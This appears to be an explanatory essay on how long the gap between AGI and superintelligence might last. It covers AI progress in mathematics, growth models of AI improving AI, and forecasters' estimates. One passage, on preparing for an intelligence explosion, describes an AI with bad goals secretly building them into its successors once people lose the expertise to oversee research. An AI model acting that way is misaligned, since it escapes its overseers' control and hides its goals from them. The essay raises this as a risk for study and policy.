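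*Advice for a (young) investigator in the first and last days*, a talk from CBMM, a research centre at MIT, shows that AI has reached human level on successive tests faster and faster. It took until 2015 to do so on a test released in 1998, and less time on later tests. But these times run from a test's publication to when AI matched a single human baseline, so they don't show how long AI took to get from the level of the weakest people to that of the best.

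### Mathematics and robotics

Language models have crossed most of the human range in mathematics in about three years. Patel (2026) recalls in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that in 2023 they could not reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2024 they could barely solve any problems from a high-school competition. In 2025 they reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students.

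The next big test for AI models was FrontierMath, a set of very difficult problems whose answers mathematicians already know. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that the best score rose from 40% at the end of 2025 to 94% by September 2026. He had forecast 32% for the end of 2026, and was more optimistic than most. Epoch AI has since made a test of problems with no known answers. Its 68 problems were all posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and were still open in August 2026 (Burnham, *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős*).

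On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. Independent mathematicians confirmed the proof, which is 17 million lines of Lean code, with several proof checkers. A language model had first solved a somewhat famous open problem only six months earlier, according to Williams (2026) in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050.

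The proof doesn't show that Claude alone is better than the best mathematicians. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge began with an easier version of the mathematics and then steered the work towards an area where he hoped to combine two ideas. Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Mathematicians are also still checking a 900-page draft proof that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI.

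Explaining the result has been harder than proving it. *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026) reports that Alpöge's attempt at a version for human readers passed 250,000 pages, and that he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". Making a proof understandable is part of a mathematician's job, and the best mathematicians are still better at it than AI.

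As with Go, how long AI took to cross the human range in mathematics depends on where we start counting. Counting from 1956, when a computer program called the Logic Theorist proved theorems, it took 70 years, longer than in chess. Most of the progress came at the end of that period.

Robots have improved much more slowly than language models. An old assessment by AI Impacts put them in the "fumbling and slow part" of the human range on some tasks, and cited an estimate that grasping had gone less than 1% of the way to human level in 20 years. Progress has sped up since. Ege Erdil, an AI researcher and a guest in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), expects that in 2027 AI will control robots well enough to fold laundry at roughly human speed. That would match an ability most adults have, decades after factories began using robots in the 1960s.

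Part of the difference comes from training. Language models first learn from human writing, and they quickly reach an ordinary standard because the internet is full of ordinary work. Examples of the best work are scarce, so further progress needs another source of feedback. In mathematics, a proof checker provides it. Robots have neither a comparable stock of examples nor an easy way to practise in the real world.

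Yudkowsky has since said that he underestimated how long AI would take to get from an apparent village idiot to an apparent Einstein. He added that this progress took less than 7% of AI's 75-year history, or about five years. His diagram could be right about the proportions and still be a poor guide to planning, because a government can do a lot in five years.

### Whether there will be a human-level stage

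AI is far above human level at some tasks and below it at others. Patel (2026) complains in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems, some of the most famous in mathematics, but can't be his video editor. The leading models also have different strengths. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra set a record of 170 on Epoch AI's index for mathematics but scored 164 for software engineering, behind Claude Fable 5.1's 167.

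AI will probably never be merely human-level. Suppose an AI needs 21 skills to count as AGI. It reaches the level of a median professional in one skill every six months, and then takes three years to match the best human in that skill. The last skill reaches the median ten years after the first. By then, the AI has matched or passed the best human in 15 of the 21 skills, so the first AGI is superhuman or close to it in most of them.

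If each skill instead took 12 years to go from the median to the best, the AI would spend two years within the human range at everything. A human-level stage therefore requires the last skill to enter the human range before the first one leaves it. If "everything" includes arithmetic, this can no longer happen, because computers have been better than people at arithmetic for about 80 years. Such a stage could exist only for a narrower set of skills that AI acquired at around the same time.

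The gap between AGI and superintelligence can be long even without a human-level stage. In the example with three-year crossings, the last skill matches the best human in year 13, so superintelligence must come at least three years after AGI. If that skill took as long as chess did to cross the human range, the gap would be several decades, even though the AI would be superhuman at nearly everything else throughout. Progress in mathematics is weak evidence of when superintelligence will arrive, unless it also speeds up the slowest skill.

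### If coordination is one of the last skills

Long-term coordination could well be among the last skills AI acquires. Agents still struggle when their tasks depend on one another, and it can take years to find out whether a hospital director's decisions were right, so there is little data to train on.

Until it arrived, people would keep directing large operations while AI did more and more of the work within them. Some of the AI's strengths might make up for the weak skill. For example, an AI that excels at programming can write software to track which tasks depend on which, much as the platform behind the Fermat proof did. That software would help with schedules and drawings, but probably not with handling a dishonest supplier.

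An AI's success at running a large operation could rise abruptly once its coordination reached human level. Suppose an operation succeeds only if ten abilities all work. If nine work 99% of the time and coordination works 10% of the time, the operation succeeds about 9% of the time. Raising coordination to 90% raises the success rate to 82%, although an index that averaged the ten abilities would rise by only eight percentage points.

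The first AI workforce able to run a large operation might then direct it about as well as a good human manager, while doing the science and programming far better than any human staff. In that case, nobody would have tested whether a human-level AI could run one. Karnofsky's argument would also change, because its critics assume that the copies have no technology or skill that people lack. Copies that coordinated only as well as people might still be much better than people at hacking or designing weapons.

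A skill that AI acquires late could also improve slowly. If each important decision takes years to judge, AI might stay at the level of a mediocre director for a long time, and people would have time to see what it could do.

### Whether AI research will follow mathematics

Patel thinks that the rapid progress in mathematics is a preview of what will happen in AI research. Ord objects that he sees "very little evidence" that AI can ask powerful questions or find profound new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that AI has solved a Millennium Prize problem without that ability. He also thinks the ability matters less in AI research. Mathematicians value a proof largely for the understanding it brings, whereas an AI company mainly wants to know whether a new training method works.

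Patel also thinks many advances in AI come from persistence and connecting known ideas, which models already do well. His example is the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which researchers published in 2017. Several of them had already seen the value of attention, the transformer's central mechanism. Patel's friend Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, argues that somebody could have invented the transformer two years earlier.

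The usual objection is that mathematical results can be checked easily and with certainty. Yates (2026) notes in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* that checking a proof in Lean is far stricter than asking another model whether an argument looks convincing. An experiment in AI research takes computing time, and its result can be misleading.

Patel answers in his later discussion that AI research has good measures of its own. These include how well a model predicts text it has not seen, how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game, and whether a model trained only on pre-1700 material could work out general relativity. He adds that improvements on one task often carry over to others. Researchers invented the transformer for translation, and it turned out to work for images too.

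Random errors in experiments are a smaller obstacle than they seem, because only the apparent successes need repeating. Suppose one idea in 1,000 improves training, and an experiment always detects it but also gives a false positive for 5% of the useless ideas. Testing all 1,000 gives about 51 apparent successes, only one of them real. Repeating the experiment on those 51 leaves three or four, and a third round usually leaves only the real one. The repeats add about 55 experiments to the original 1,000.

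Repeating experiments doesn't correct errors that recur every time. If a method works in small models but fails in large ones, every small experiment will give the same wrong result, and discovering the failure may require a very expensive training run. Researchers can also measure the wrong thing. Cindy Wu, one of Patel's critics, argues that turning a vague goal into something a model can't game is most of the work of making AGI. Patel replies by pointing to a study he helped fund, in which better data explained more of the progress in early-stage training since 2019 than better model designs did. The main data improvements were in filtering and generating text. Machine-learning researchers can do that without expertise in other fields, but they still need to know which abilities the data should produce.

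The comparison with mathematics is strongest for research that small, quick experiments can settle, and weakest for choosing what to measure. Real research at AI companies involves both. Naam finds that the length of task AI could complete in OpenAI's own work, at an 80% success rate, grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations from METR's tests predicted. Yet AI solved a Millennium Prize problem that September.

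## How AI that improves AI could shorten the gap

The time between AGI and superintelligence depends partly on what drives progress after AGI arrives. Genewein and colleagues describe four routes:

- scaling, in which companies train larger models with more data and computing power;
- new paradigms, in which researchers replace today's methods with fundamentally different ones, such as hardware that works more like neurons;
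- collectives, in which many AGIs work together and outdo any large human organisation;
- recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI.

Forecasters can extrapolate a past trend only for scaling, and even then nobody knows how much ability the next thousandfold increase in computing power would add. Progress on one route can also help with another. For example, AI researchers might discover a new paradigm, which companies could then scale up.

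Recursive self-improvement matters most to the length of the gap because it could keep accelerating progress. It has no historical precedent, and Genewein and colleagues think it could lead to explosive growth in ability, stall fairly quickly, or produce any outcome in between.

AI could improve AI in three ways that resemble how humans became more capable. It can improve the code and hardware designs of its successors, much as genetic evolution changed humans. It can also leave behind proofs, tools and worked answers for later AIs to learn from, as people do through culture. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, became superhuman at chess and Go by learning from its own games in this way, while its basic design stayed the same. Finally, AIs can specialise, as people did once farmers grew enough food to support those in other jobs, such as physicists, and can invest the resources they save in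 further growth.

### Good's argument

The mathematician I. J. Good gave the classic argument for an "intelligence explosion" in 1965. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, quotes it and points out that the fourth step below is only implicit in Good's version:

1. An "ultraintelligent machine" far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
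3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines could design better ones still, and so on.
5. Machine intelligence would therefore leave human intelligence far behind.

Good's argument starts with a machine that is already superintelligent, so it doesn't directly address how long the gap before superintelligence would last. To apply it to the gap, we need to start instead with an AI that is about as good as human researchers at designing AI. Such an AI might not be an AGI, since it could be very bad at other work, such as running a hospital.

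The fourth step is also weaker than it looks, because "better" could mean only slightly better. If one machine adds 10% of the original's ability, the next adds 5%, the next 2.5%, and so on, the total gain never exceeds 20%. Each design could also take ten years. Whether the process would explode depends on how large the improvements are and how long they take.

### A model of research that speeds itself up

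Most recent attempts to answer this adapt a model of research that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Let *A* be the level of technology and *L* the number of researchers. Then

d*A*/d*t* = *δL*<sup>*λ*</sup>*A*<sup>1−*β*</sup>.

The left-hand side is the speed of progress, and *δ* is the productivity of each researcher. The "stepping on toes" parameter *λ* is below 1 if researchers duplicate one another's work. It also applies to teams of agents. The parameter *β* describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If *β* is 0.5 and technology has improved fourfold, the same researchers achieve half the percentage growth they did before. With a fixed number of human researchers, growth therefore keeps slowing.

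AI changes this because better technology can supply more researchers. Suppose AI does all the research, and *A* measures its efficiency, meaning how much research labour a company gets from each unit of computing power. If the company has computing power *C*, then *L* = *CA*. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

d*A*/d*t* = *δC*<sup>*λ*</sup>*A*<sup>1+*λ*−*β*</sup>.

If *C* stays fixed, we can write this as

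d*A*/d*t* = *kA*<sup>*r*</sup>, where *r* = 1 + *λ* − *β*

and *k* is a constant. Each time efficiency doubles, the company has twice as many AI researchers, which multiplies the growth rate by 2<sup>*λ*</sup>. But the remaining ideas are harder to find, which divides it by 2<sup>*β*</sup>. Growth therefore speeds up if *λ* is greater than *β*, or equivalently if *r* is greater than 1.

Each doubling takes 2<sup>1−*r*</sup> times as long as the one before. Ten doublings multiply efficiency by 1,024. If the first takes three months, the totals are:

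| *r* | Time for all ten doublings | Time for the tenth alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | About 17 months | 26 days |
| 1 | 30 months | 3 months |
| 0.8 | About 60 months | 10 months |

So a fairly small change in *r* makes the difference between a year and a half and five years.

Some papers define *r* differently. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the ratio *λ*/*β*. Both versions equal 1 when *λ* equals *β*, so either can be used to tell whether growth speeds up, but they can give different answers for how much. If *λ* is 0.6 and *β* is 0.5, the ratio is 1.2 but the exponent in the equation is only 1.1. Using the ratio as the exponent would give 17 months for ten doublings, instead of the correct figure of about 22.

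### Why generation time matters

When *r* is 1.2 in this example, the model predicts infinite efficiency, a mathematical singularity, after about 23 months. Ord isn't sure that anyone in the field expects this to happen, since growth would run into some limit first. He also thinks the equation makes explosive growth look easier than it is, because it assumes that every improvement immediately helps with the next one.

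In practice, AI improves in steps, because a company has to design, train and deploy a model before that model can help build its successor. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time. If the generation time can't fall below some minimum, only a limited number of generations can fit into any finite period. Each generation adds a finite amount of ability, so ability can't become infinite in a finite time.

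Growth can be faster than exponential even if the time between AI generations stays the same. Suppose a new generation arrives every six months, and successive generations multiply ability by 2, 4, 8 and 16. After two years, ability has grown 1,024-fold and its growth rate is still rising.

For a true singularity, the generation time must shrink towards zero fast enough for infinitely many generations to fit into a finite period. Ability must also rise without levelling off, though the gain from each generation needn't grow. Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher, gave an example in 1985. Suppose AI takes over the work of making computers faster, and the first doubling of speed takes two years. The AI then runs twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the next six months, and so on. Infinitely many doublings would take four years in total.

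Generations that keep getting shorter don't always lead to a singularity. If they took a year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter and so on, the total time would grow without limit. Even so, more than 12,000 generations would fit into the first ten years.

The same is true if we add a minimum to Solomonoff's example, so that no doubling can take less than a month. The first five doublings take just under four years, and computers then double in speed every month, or about 4,000-fold a year. With this minimum, their speed never becomes infinite, but people would still have very little time to react.

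Ord thinks a minimum generation time is very likely. An AI can redesign the software tools around it in seconds, but designing a better training process takes months, and a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines could take decades. The quickest loops would soon run out of improvements if the slower parts stayed the same. He suggests that growth during an intelligence explosion might first speed up as AI shortened the generation time, then continue at a fast but steady exponential rate, and finally level off.

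This correction affects the mathematics more than the length of the gap. Ord points out that if AI made research ten times as fast, with no further acceleration, a decade of progress would take a year.

It would also be hard to tell from early data which kind of growth was happening. If ability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, growth would be faster than exponential, but continuing that pattern would never produce a singularity. Whether a singularity occurs depends on all future generation times, which can't be determined from a few months of measurements. Ord proposes that governments consider requiring leading companies to report their generation times.

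*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) also treats the length of the development cycle as a limit on how fast the loop can amplify itself, and adds that companies can produce a self-amplifying loop together even if none could alone. Suppose each improvement leads on average to 0.4 further improvements at the company that made it. Progress at that company alone would die out. But if two rivals copy the improvement and each gets another 0.4 from it, the total is 1.2, and progress across the industry becomes self-amplifying. A regulator who looked at each company separately would miss the industry-wide loop.

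### More AI researchers or better ones

When *A* measures efficiency, the growth model describes a company that can run more and more AI researchers without any of them becoming more intelligent. Ord calls this an efficiency explosion or a labour explosion, and warns that it does not model an intelligence explosion. He regards it as something of a lower bound, since the AIs could also work on making their successors more intelligent.

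The model also assumes that enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, finds this implausible because it implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli instead divides research into tasks that all have to be done. Capability is the share of those tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much work AI does on them per unit of computing power. Without more chips or more human researchers, progress keeps accelerating only if both improve fast enough.

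To see why efficiency isn't enough, suppose AI can do 90% of the tasks and becomes so efficient that it finishes them instantly. The human researchers can all move to the remaining 10%, so there are ten times as many people on each of those tasks. If extra work on one task can't make up for too little work on another, research speeds up at most tenfold. In general, the largest possible speed-up is

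1 / (1 − *α*)<sup>1/(1−*σ*)</sup>,

where *α* is the share of tasks that AI can do and *σ* measures how easily one task can substitute for another. With Tadepalli's central value for *σ*, 0.61, the limit for 90% automation is about 370-fold rather than tenfold. Either way, further gains in efficiency eventually stop helping unless AI also learns to do more of the remaining tasks.

An AI that can do more tasks isn't enough either. Suppose a company has 1,000 human researchers and enough computing power for its AI to do the work of another 2,000. Teaching the AI more tasks gives the company more freedom in assigning work, but the total can't exceed the work of 3,000 people unless the company gets more work out of the same computers.

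Tadepalli uses past data to estimate whether each kind of progress has been fast enough. Efficiency grew about 2.51-fold a year while the number of researchers grew about 2.36-fold, so each doubling of research effort produced 1.07 doublings of efficiency. That figure is barely above the threshold of 1 and very uncertain, because the four underlying estimates of efficiency growth range from about 9% a year to more than threefold. The lowest estimate would give only about 0.1 doublings.

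The estimate for capability is much higher, at 3.45, but it depends on Tadepalli's bold assumption that AI can do every research task shorter than its METR time horizon and none of the longer ones. On that basis, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the research work that still needs people. Yet models with long horizons on programming tasks have failed to design useful AI evaluations. If research contains many short tasks that need this kind of judgement, the real return to capability is lower.

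In simulations that allowed for uncertainty in the inputs, both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of cases. Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion. A more robust result is that efficiency had the lower return in 80% of cases. Better data on how quickly AI is becoming cheaper to run at a given level of performance would therefore reduce the uncertainty most.

The problem with the students and Radford partly remains. Tadepalli treats doing a task brilliantly as equivalent to doing it adequately but more efficiently. That may be reasonable for debugging, but much less so for choosing a research direction. The model would count an AI that chose better than any human only as more efficient, so it leaves out an intelligence explosion driven by superhuman judgement.

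### Research taste

The AI Futures Project's model centres on research taste, the judgement that determines how much a company learns from each experiment. In the model, AI first automates coding, which lets the company set up experiments faster. But the company has limited computing power to run them, so extra coders eventually help very little, and progress then depends on research taste.

Suppose a company can run 100 experiments a month, and two of them lead to useful improvements. If a better AI chooses the experiments and ten lead to useful improvements, the company makes five times as many with the same computers and no extra workers. Those improvements may produce an AI that is even better at choosing experiments. Even after most experiments succeed, the AI can make further gains by choosing ones it would learn more from.

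The group asks whether this loop could sustain itself without better coding or more computing power, a scenario it calls a "taste-only singularity". That depends on whether taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find. The group estimates the improvement in taste partly from how much more the best human researchers get out of an experiment than median ones, and partly from how quickly AI has crossed the human range on other tasks.

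With the group's median assumptions, taste alone isn't enough. Each doubling of AI's speedup of software research takes 20% longer than the last, so if the first took three months, the tenth would take more than 15. In 38% of simulations, however, the doublings get faster. The full model also includes growing computing power, so it can reach superintelligence even when taste alone would not. The results range from a takeoff of a few months to an intelligence explosion that stalls until the company gets more chips.

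There is little evidence about research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments to run. AI crossed the range of human ability much faster in mathematics than in chess, and neither closely resembles choosing experiments. The group acknowledges that many of its inputs are intuitive guesses. But it has good reason to separate taste from the number of workers, because adding more AIs with the same poor idea would only get that idea tested sooner.

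### Loops through chips and the wider economy

The models so far mostly hold the number of chips fixed or assume that it grows independently of AI progress. But AI could also design better chips and help manufacture more of them. And if AI made the economy richer, companies would have more money to spend on research.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models two feedback loops. In the technological loop, research in one sector makes research in other sectors more productive. For example, a better chip lets a company run more AI software researchers, who then help design the next chip. In the economic loop, higher output pays for more research. In the model, growth becomes explosive if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns to ideas, even if neither is strong enough alone.

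In a simple simulation by Davidson and colleagues, based on trends in AI progress, AI fully automates software research but only 5% of the work in other sectors. The model reaches a singularity within six years. This can happen even if there are tasks AI can't yet do, provided it learns to do them fast enough.

Ord's correction applies here too. When an equation has no minimum generation time, a singularity in it is best read as a sign that growth would speed up greatly, not as a prediction of infinite output in year six. Designing chips, building factories and spending the resulting income all take time, and the wider loops have much longer generations than software does.

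Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives rough odds, based on judgement rather than measurement, that each loop could sustain acceleration by itself: about 50% for software, 65% for better chip technology and 80% for producing more chips. The order makes sense because software progress always needs new ideas, while a company can build a second chip factory without discovering anything new. But expanding chip production is slow. A factory that takes three years to build can't help until well into a ten-year gap, while a software loop could shorten that gap within months of starting.

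### The case for expecting an explosion

Chan and colleagues argue that a software-driven intelligence explosion is a serious possibility. They define an intelligence explosion as AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of progress into months or less. The group includes the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic. Tom Davidson and Anton Korinek helped write both this paper and the economic model with two loops, so the two works are not fully independent.

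Chan and colleagues expect AI companies to automate their own research before most other work. AI research is mostly digital and has many clear measures of success. The companies also know it better than any other kind of work, and automating it would give them a large advantage over competitors.

If AI could do the work of expert researchers, an AI company could run far more of them than it now employs. OpenAI can generate about 10<sup>13</sup> tokens a day. In tests on AI research tasks, models used about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, roughly a researcher's working day. At that rate, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, and Chan and colleagues put the range at 2 million to 200 million. Leading AI companies employ only thousands. The calculation assumes that an AI with expert ability would cost about as much to run as current models.

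One argument that so many extra researchers could matter is that progress would probably slow dramatically if today's companies had a tenth as many. That slowdown is likely, but it doesn't follow that ten times as many researchers would speed progress up dramatically. A restaurant would serve far fewer meals if it lost nine-tenths of its cooks, but it might serve only a few more if it put ten times as many in the same kitchen. The argument works best if AI companies are short of researchers rather than computing power for experiments.

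Chan and colleagues then argue that the feedback loop could overcome diminishing returns. They rely on estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill for three areas of AI research, where the central values of *λ*/*β* lie between 1.2 and 1.9. The underlying numbers average 1.40 for *λ* and 1.01 for *β*, so each doubling of software quality would take 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling took 4.5 months, progress would be ten times as fast as today after about 17 months.

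The average *λ* of 1.40 is puzzling, because Jones's model normally assumes that *λ* is at most 1, since researchers get in one another's way. At 1.40, doubling the number of researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast. If we set *λ* to 1 and keep its ratio to *β* the same, the tenfold acceleration takes about 23 months, which is slower but hardly weakens the case for concern.

The uncertainty in the ratio matters more. For two of the three research areas, the 90% intervals include values below 1, at which progress would slow down. Chan and colleagues also think the estimates could be too high or too low. They come from years when computing power was growing fast, so some of the progress credited to researchers may have come from larger computers. But most of the estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training. They also treat a better AI as equivalent to a larger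 number of ordinary ones, which undervalues it if no number of mediocre researchers can replace a genius.

Chan and colleagues consider the evidence mixed on other obstacles, including limited computing power for experiments and long training runs. They think AI does not yet contribute enough to research to start an explosion but is probably getting close. They conclude that an explosion is plausible enough to prepare for. That conclusion is reasonable given such uncertain numbers, and it would be just as reasonable if the central estimate of the ratio were slightly below 1.

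Preparation has to happen before an intelligence explosion, which would leave little time for making laws. Chan and colleagues want companies to report how much of their research AI does and how they divide their spending between people, experiments and AI researchers. They also want governments to develop ways to limit the pace of the research. People could lose the expertise to oversee research they no longer did, and an AI with bad goals could then secretly build those goals into its successors. It would not have to seize computers or recruit followers first, because the company would already have put it in charge of the work.

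### How much shorter the gap could become

Suppose the distance from AGI to superintelligence is equal to ten years of software progress at today's pace. If ability doubles every 4.5 months, that is about 27 doublings. The time they take depends on how the loop behaves:

| Assumption | Time to cross the gap |
|---|---|
| Every doubling takes 4.5 months | 10 years |
| Each doubling takes 76% as long as the last, as in Chan and colleagues' example | 19 months |
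| The same, but no doubling takes less than a month | 3 years |
| Each doubling takes 15% longer than the last (*r* = 0.8) | About 99 years |

The 19-month figure relies on the last doubling taking about three hours. Ord's correction matters because no company could design, train and test a major new model in an afternoon. A one-month minimum nearly doubles the gap, to three years, which is still far less than ten.

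The 99-year figure is too pessimistic for a different reason. All four calculations leave out the initial jump in research speed when millions of AI researchers join a few thousand human ones. If research became ten times as fast, the 99 years would shrink to about ten, and more chips would reduce that further. The size of the jump could therefore matter as much as whether the loop sustains itself. A loop that slowed down after two years of very rapid progress might already have reached superintelligence.

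The loop could also start before AGI arrives, since automating AI research doesn't require human-level ability at everything. Some of the acceleration would then shorten the wait for AGI rather than the gap after it. By the time AI matched people even at its weakest skill, AI research might already be moving very fast.

Faster AI research shortens the gap only if it improves the skills that AI acquires last. Ord warns that even unlimited effective compute might not produce an AI that excels at everything, because current methods work best when results can be clearly scored. An AI with an infinite METR time horizon could still be weak at tasks whose results are hard to score.

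Directing a hospital project may be one of the last skills AI learns, since its most important decisions take years to judge. A much better AI might need fewer examples, or learn from the records of past hospital projects. If it could do neither, the gap would last about as long as it took to gather the missing experience, however quickly AI improved at research.

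## How long forecasters expect the gap to last

Few forecasters have estimated how long AI will take to get from AGI to superintelligence. Many more have predicted when one or the other will arrive, but one date isn't enough to work out the gap between them. The forecasters who do estimate the gap start counting from different milestones.

### Estimates of the duration

Tom Davidson's 2023 report on takeoff speeds gives one of the shortest estimates. He defined AGI as AI that could do all cognitive work, and thought AI would probably go from there to superintelligence in less than a year unless people chose to go slower. Before that, he expected AI to take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of cognitive work to all of it. The report used an economic model of automation, but the AI Futures Project notes that Davidson does not claim the model was meant to describe progress well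 once AI had taken over AI research.

In the group's 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, the takeoff from AI that automates coding to superintelligence also took about a year. Eli Lifland, one of its authors, explains the calculation in the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*. For each step between milestones, he and his colleagues estimated how long human researchers would need without AI, then divided that by how much AI would speed them up. If people would need three years for a step and AI makes research five times as fast, the step takes three-fifths of a year. Lifland considers the estimates of human research time the weakest part, because it is hard even to know how to ask people for them.

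In December 2025 the group replaced this calculation with its model of research taste. With Lifland's inputs, the new model gave a 26% chance of getting from the Automated Coder to ASI in under a year and a 43% chance in under three. Lifland raised these to 30% and 60% to allow for things the model left out. In the interview, recorded in early 2026, he put his median at two years and thought there was about a one-in-five chance that it would take more than ten.

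The AI Futures Project revised the model again in August 2026. The earlier version had left out the time a company needs to train a new AI model with each improved method. Including this time made the predicted takeoff somewhat slower and very fast takeoffs less likely.

AI researchers as a group have expected a much longer gap. Katja Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts asked them in 2022 to suppose that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. The median respondent gave a 10% chance that machines would be vastly better than people at all professions within two years of that point, and a 60% chance within 30 years.

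Grace and colleagues also asked respondents about an argument that technological progress could become more than ten times as fast within five years if AI did nearly all research. Just over half gave the argument at least an "about even" chance of being broadly correct. That is hard to reconcile with a 40% chance of still having no superintelligence after 30 years, since 25 years at ten times the usual pace would bring as much progress as 250 years at the usual pace. Perhaps many respondents answered each question without thinking about the other.

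### Predictions of a date

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, has changed his mind several times in the past year about when takeoff will begin. According to *Q1 2026 timelines update*, his median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In an interview recorded in July and published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), his median for the full automation of AI research was the end of 2028. In late November he told Patel that full automation was slightly more likely than not to happen in 2027.

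When Patel interviewed Kokotajlo and Erdil together, Kokotajlo gave a probability of more than 50% to an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert. Patel put Erdil's figure at around 20%, though Erdil said "10-20%" over the next three years. Erdil's median for full automation is 2040, but we can't treat that as the end of the gap because full automation could come years after superintelligence if it includes physical work.

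Earlier in 2026, Patel would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. He calls this superintelligence, but it is closer to the AI Futures Project's TED-AI than to its ASI, so part of the gap as that group defines it would remain.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, thinks there is a one-in-three chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government will arrive within a year unless development slows, according to Dwarkesh Patel's summary of his view, quoted in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

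If AGI has not arrived yet, any superintelligence that comes within a year must follow it by less than a year, so Christiano's estimate implies at least a one-in-three chance of a gap that short. If AGI arrived in September 2026, as Huang declared, the same prediction implies a gap of up to 14 months. Kokotajlo's prediction implies a better-than-even chance of a gap no longer than about two years. Erdil's view implies at least a 10% to 20% chance of a short gap, but if AGI comes later, his view is consistent with either a short or a long one.

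The AI Futures Project cites a 50% chance of AGI by 2030, aggregated from questions on the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold. This is an estimate of when the gap might begin, not of how long it will last.

Subtracting one median date from another is also misleading. Suppose the Automated Coder is equally likely to be two, five or 15 years away, and the gap after it is, independently, equally likely to last one, two or ten years. The median gap is two years, but the median date for superintelligence is 12 years away, seven years after the median date for the Automated Coder. Lifland's forecasts in AXRP show the same effect. His median dates for the Automated Coder and superintelligence were 2032 and about 2036, about four years apart, but his median for the time between them was two years.

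The table puts the forecasts together. Only the first six concern a duration.

| Forecaster | Date | From | To | Forecast | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | 2022 | Machines better and cheaper than people at every task | Machines vastly better than people at all professions | 10% within 2 years, 60% within 30 | Survey |
| Davidson | 2023 | AI that can do all cognitive work | Superintelligence | Probably under a year, unless people go slower | Economic model and judgement |
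| *AI 2027* | April 2025 | AI that automates coding | Superintelligence | About a year | Human research time divided by AI speedup |
| Lifland | December 2025 | Automated Coder | ASI | 30% under 1 year, 60% under 3 | Model adjusted by judgement |
| Lifland | Early 2026 | Automated Coder | ASI | Median 2 years, about 20% over 10 | Judgement informed by the model |
| AI Futures Project | August 2026 | Automated Coder | ASI | Somewhat slower than the previous version | Model with retraining added |
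| Patel | November 2026 | Date only | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030 | Comparison with mathematics |
| Kokotajlo | November 2026 | Date only | AI more competent than any human expert | Over 50% before 2029 | Trends, model and judgement |
| Erdil | November 2026 | Date only | AI more competent than any human expert | 10–20% in the next three years | Judgement |
| Christiano | November 2026 | Date only | Superintelligence able to overthrow the government | One in three within a year | Scenario and judgement |

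The forecasts that start with coding differ slightly in their starting points. The coder in *AI 2027* had to be worth 30 copies of every human coder, each working 30 times as fast. The Automated Coder only has to replace the existing staff, so it should arrive earlier and leave a longer gap.

### What the forecasters disagree about

Forecasters would still disagree if they used the same milestones. Erdil told Patel that he mainly disagrees with Kokotajlo about a software-only singularity, in which AIs improve AI so quickly on a fixed stock of chips that, for example, ten years of progress happen in six months. Erdil thinks this could happen, but he doesn't think the evidence justifies a high probability. Kokotajlo thinks that automating AI research would probably speed up progress a lot, and that weaknesses such as AI's need for huge amounts of data would then disappear fairly quickly.

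The existing data can't settle this. Tadepalli's simulations produced a software-driven explosion about half the time, and 45% of the uncertainty about whether one occurred came from one input, the rate at which AI is becoming more efficient.

The length of the gap depends heavily on how much a shortage of computing power for experiments would slow AI researchers. Lifland recalls in AXRP that in his group's model, unlimited coding labour would make research only about 15 times as fast if research taste and the computing power for experiments stayed the same. Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), a podcast with James Tillman and Tom Davidson, discusses breakthroughs such as the transformer that pay off only at large scale. An automated researcher limited to small experiments may test such an idea and reject it.

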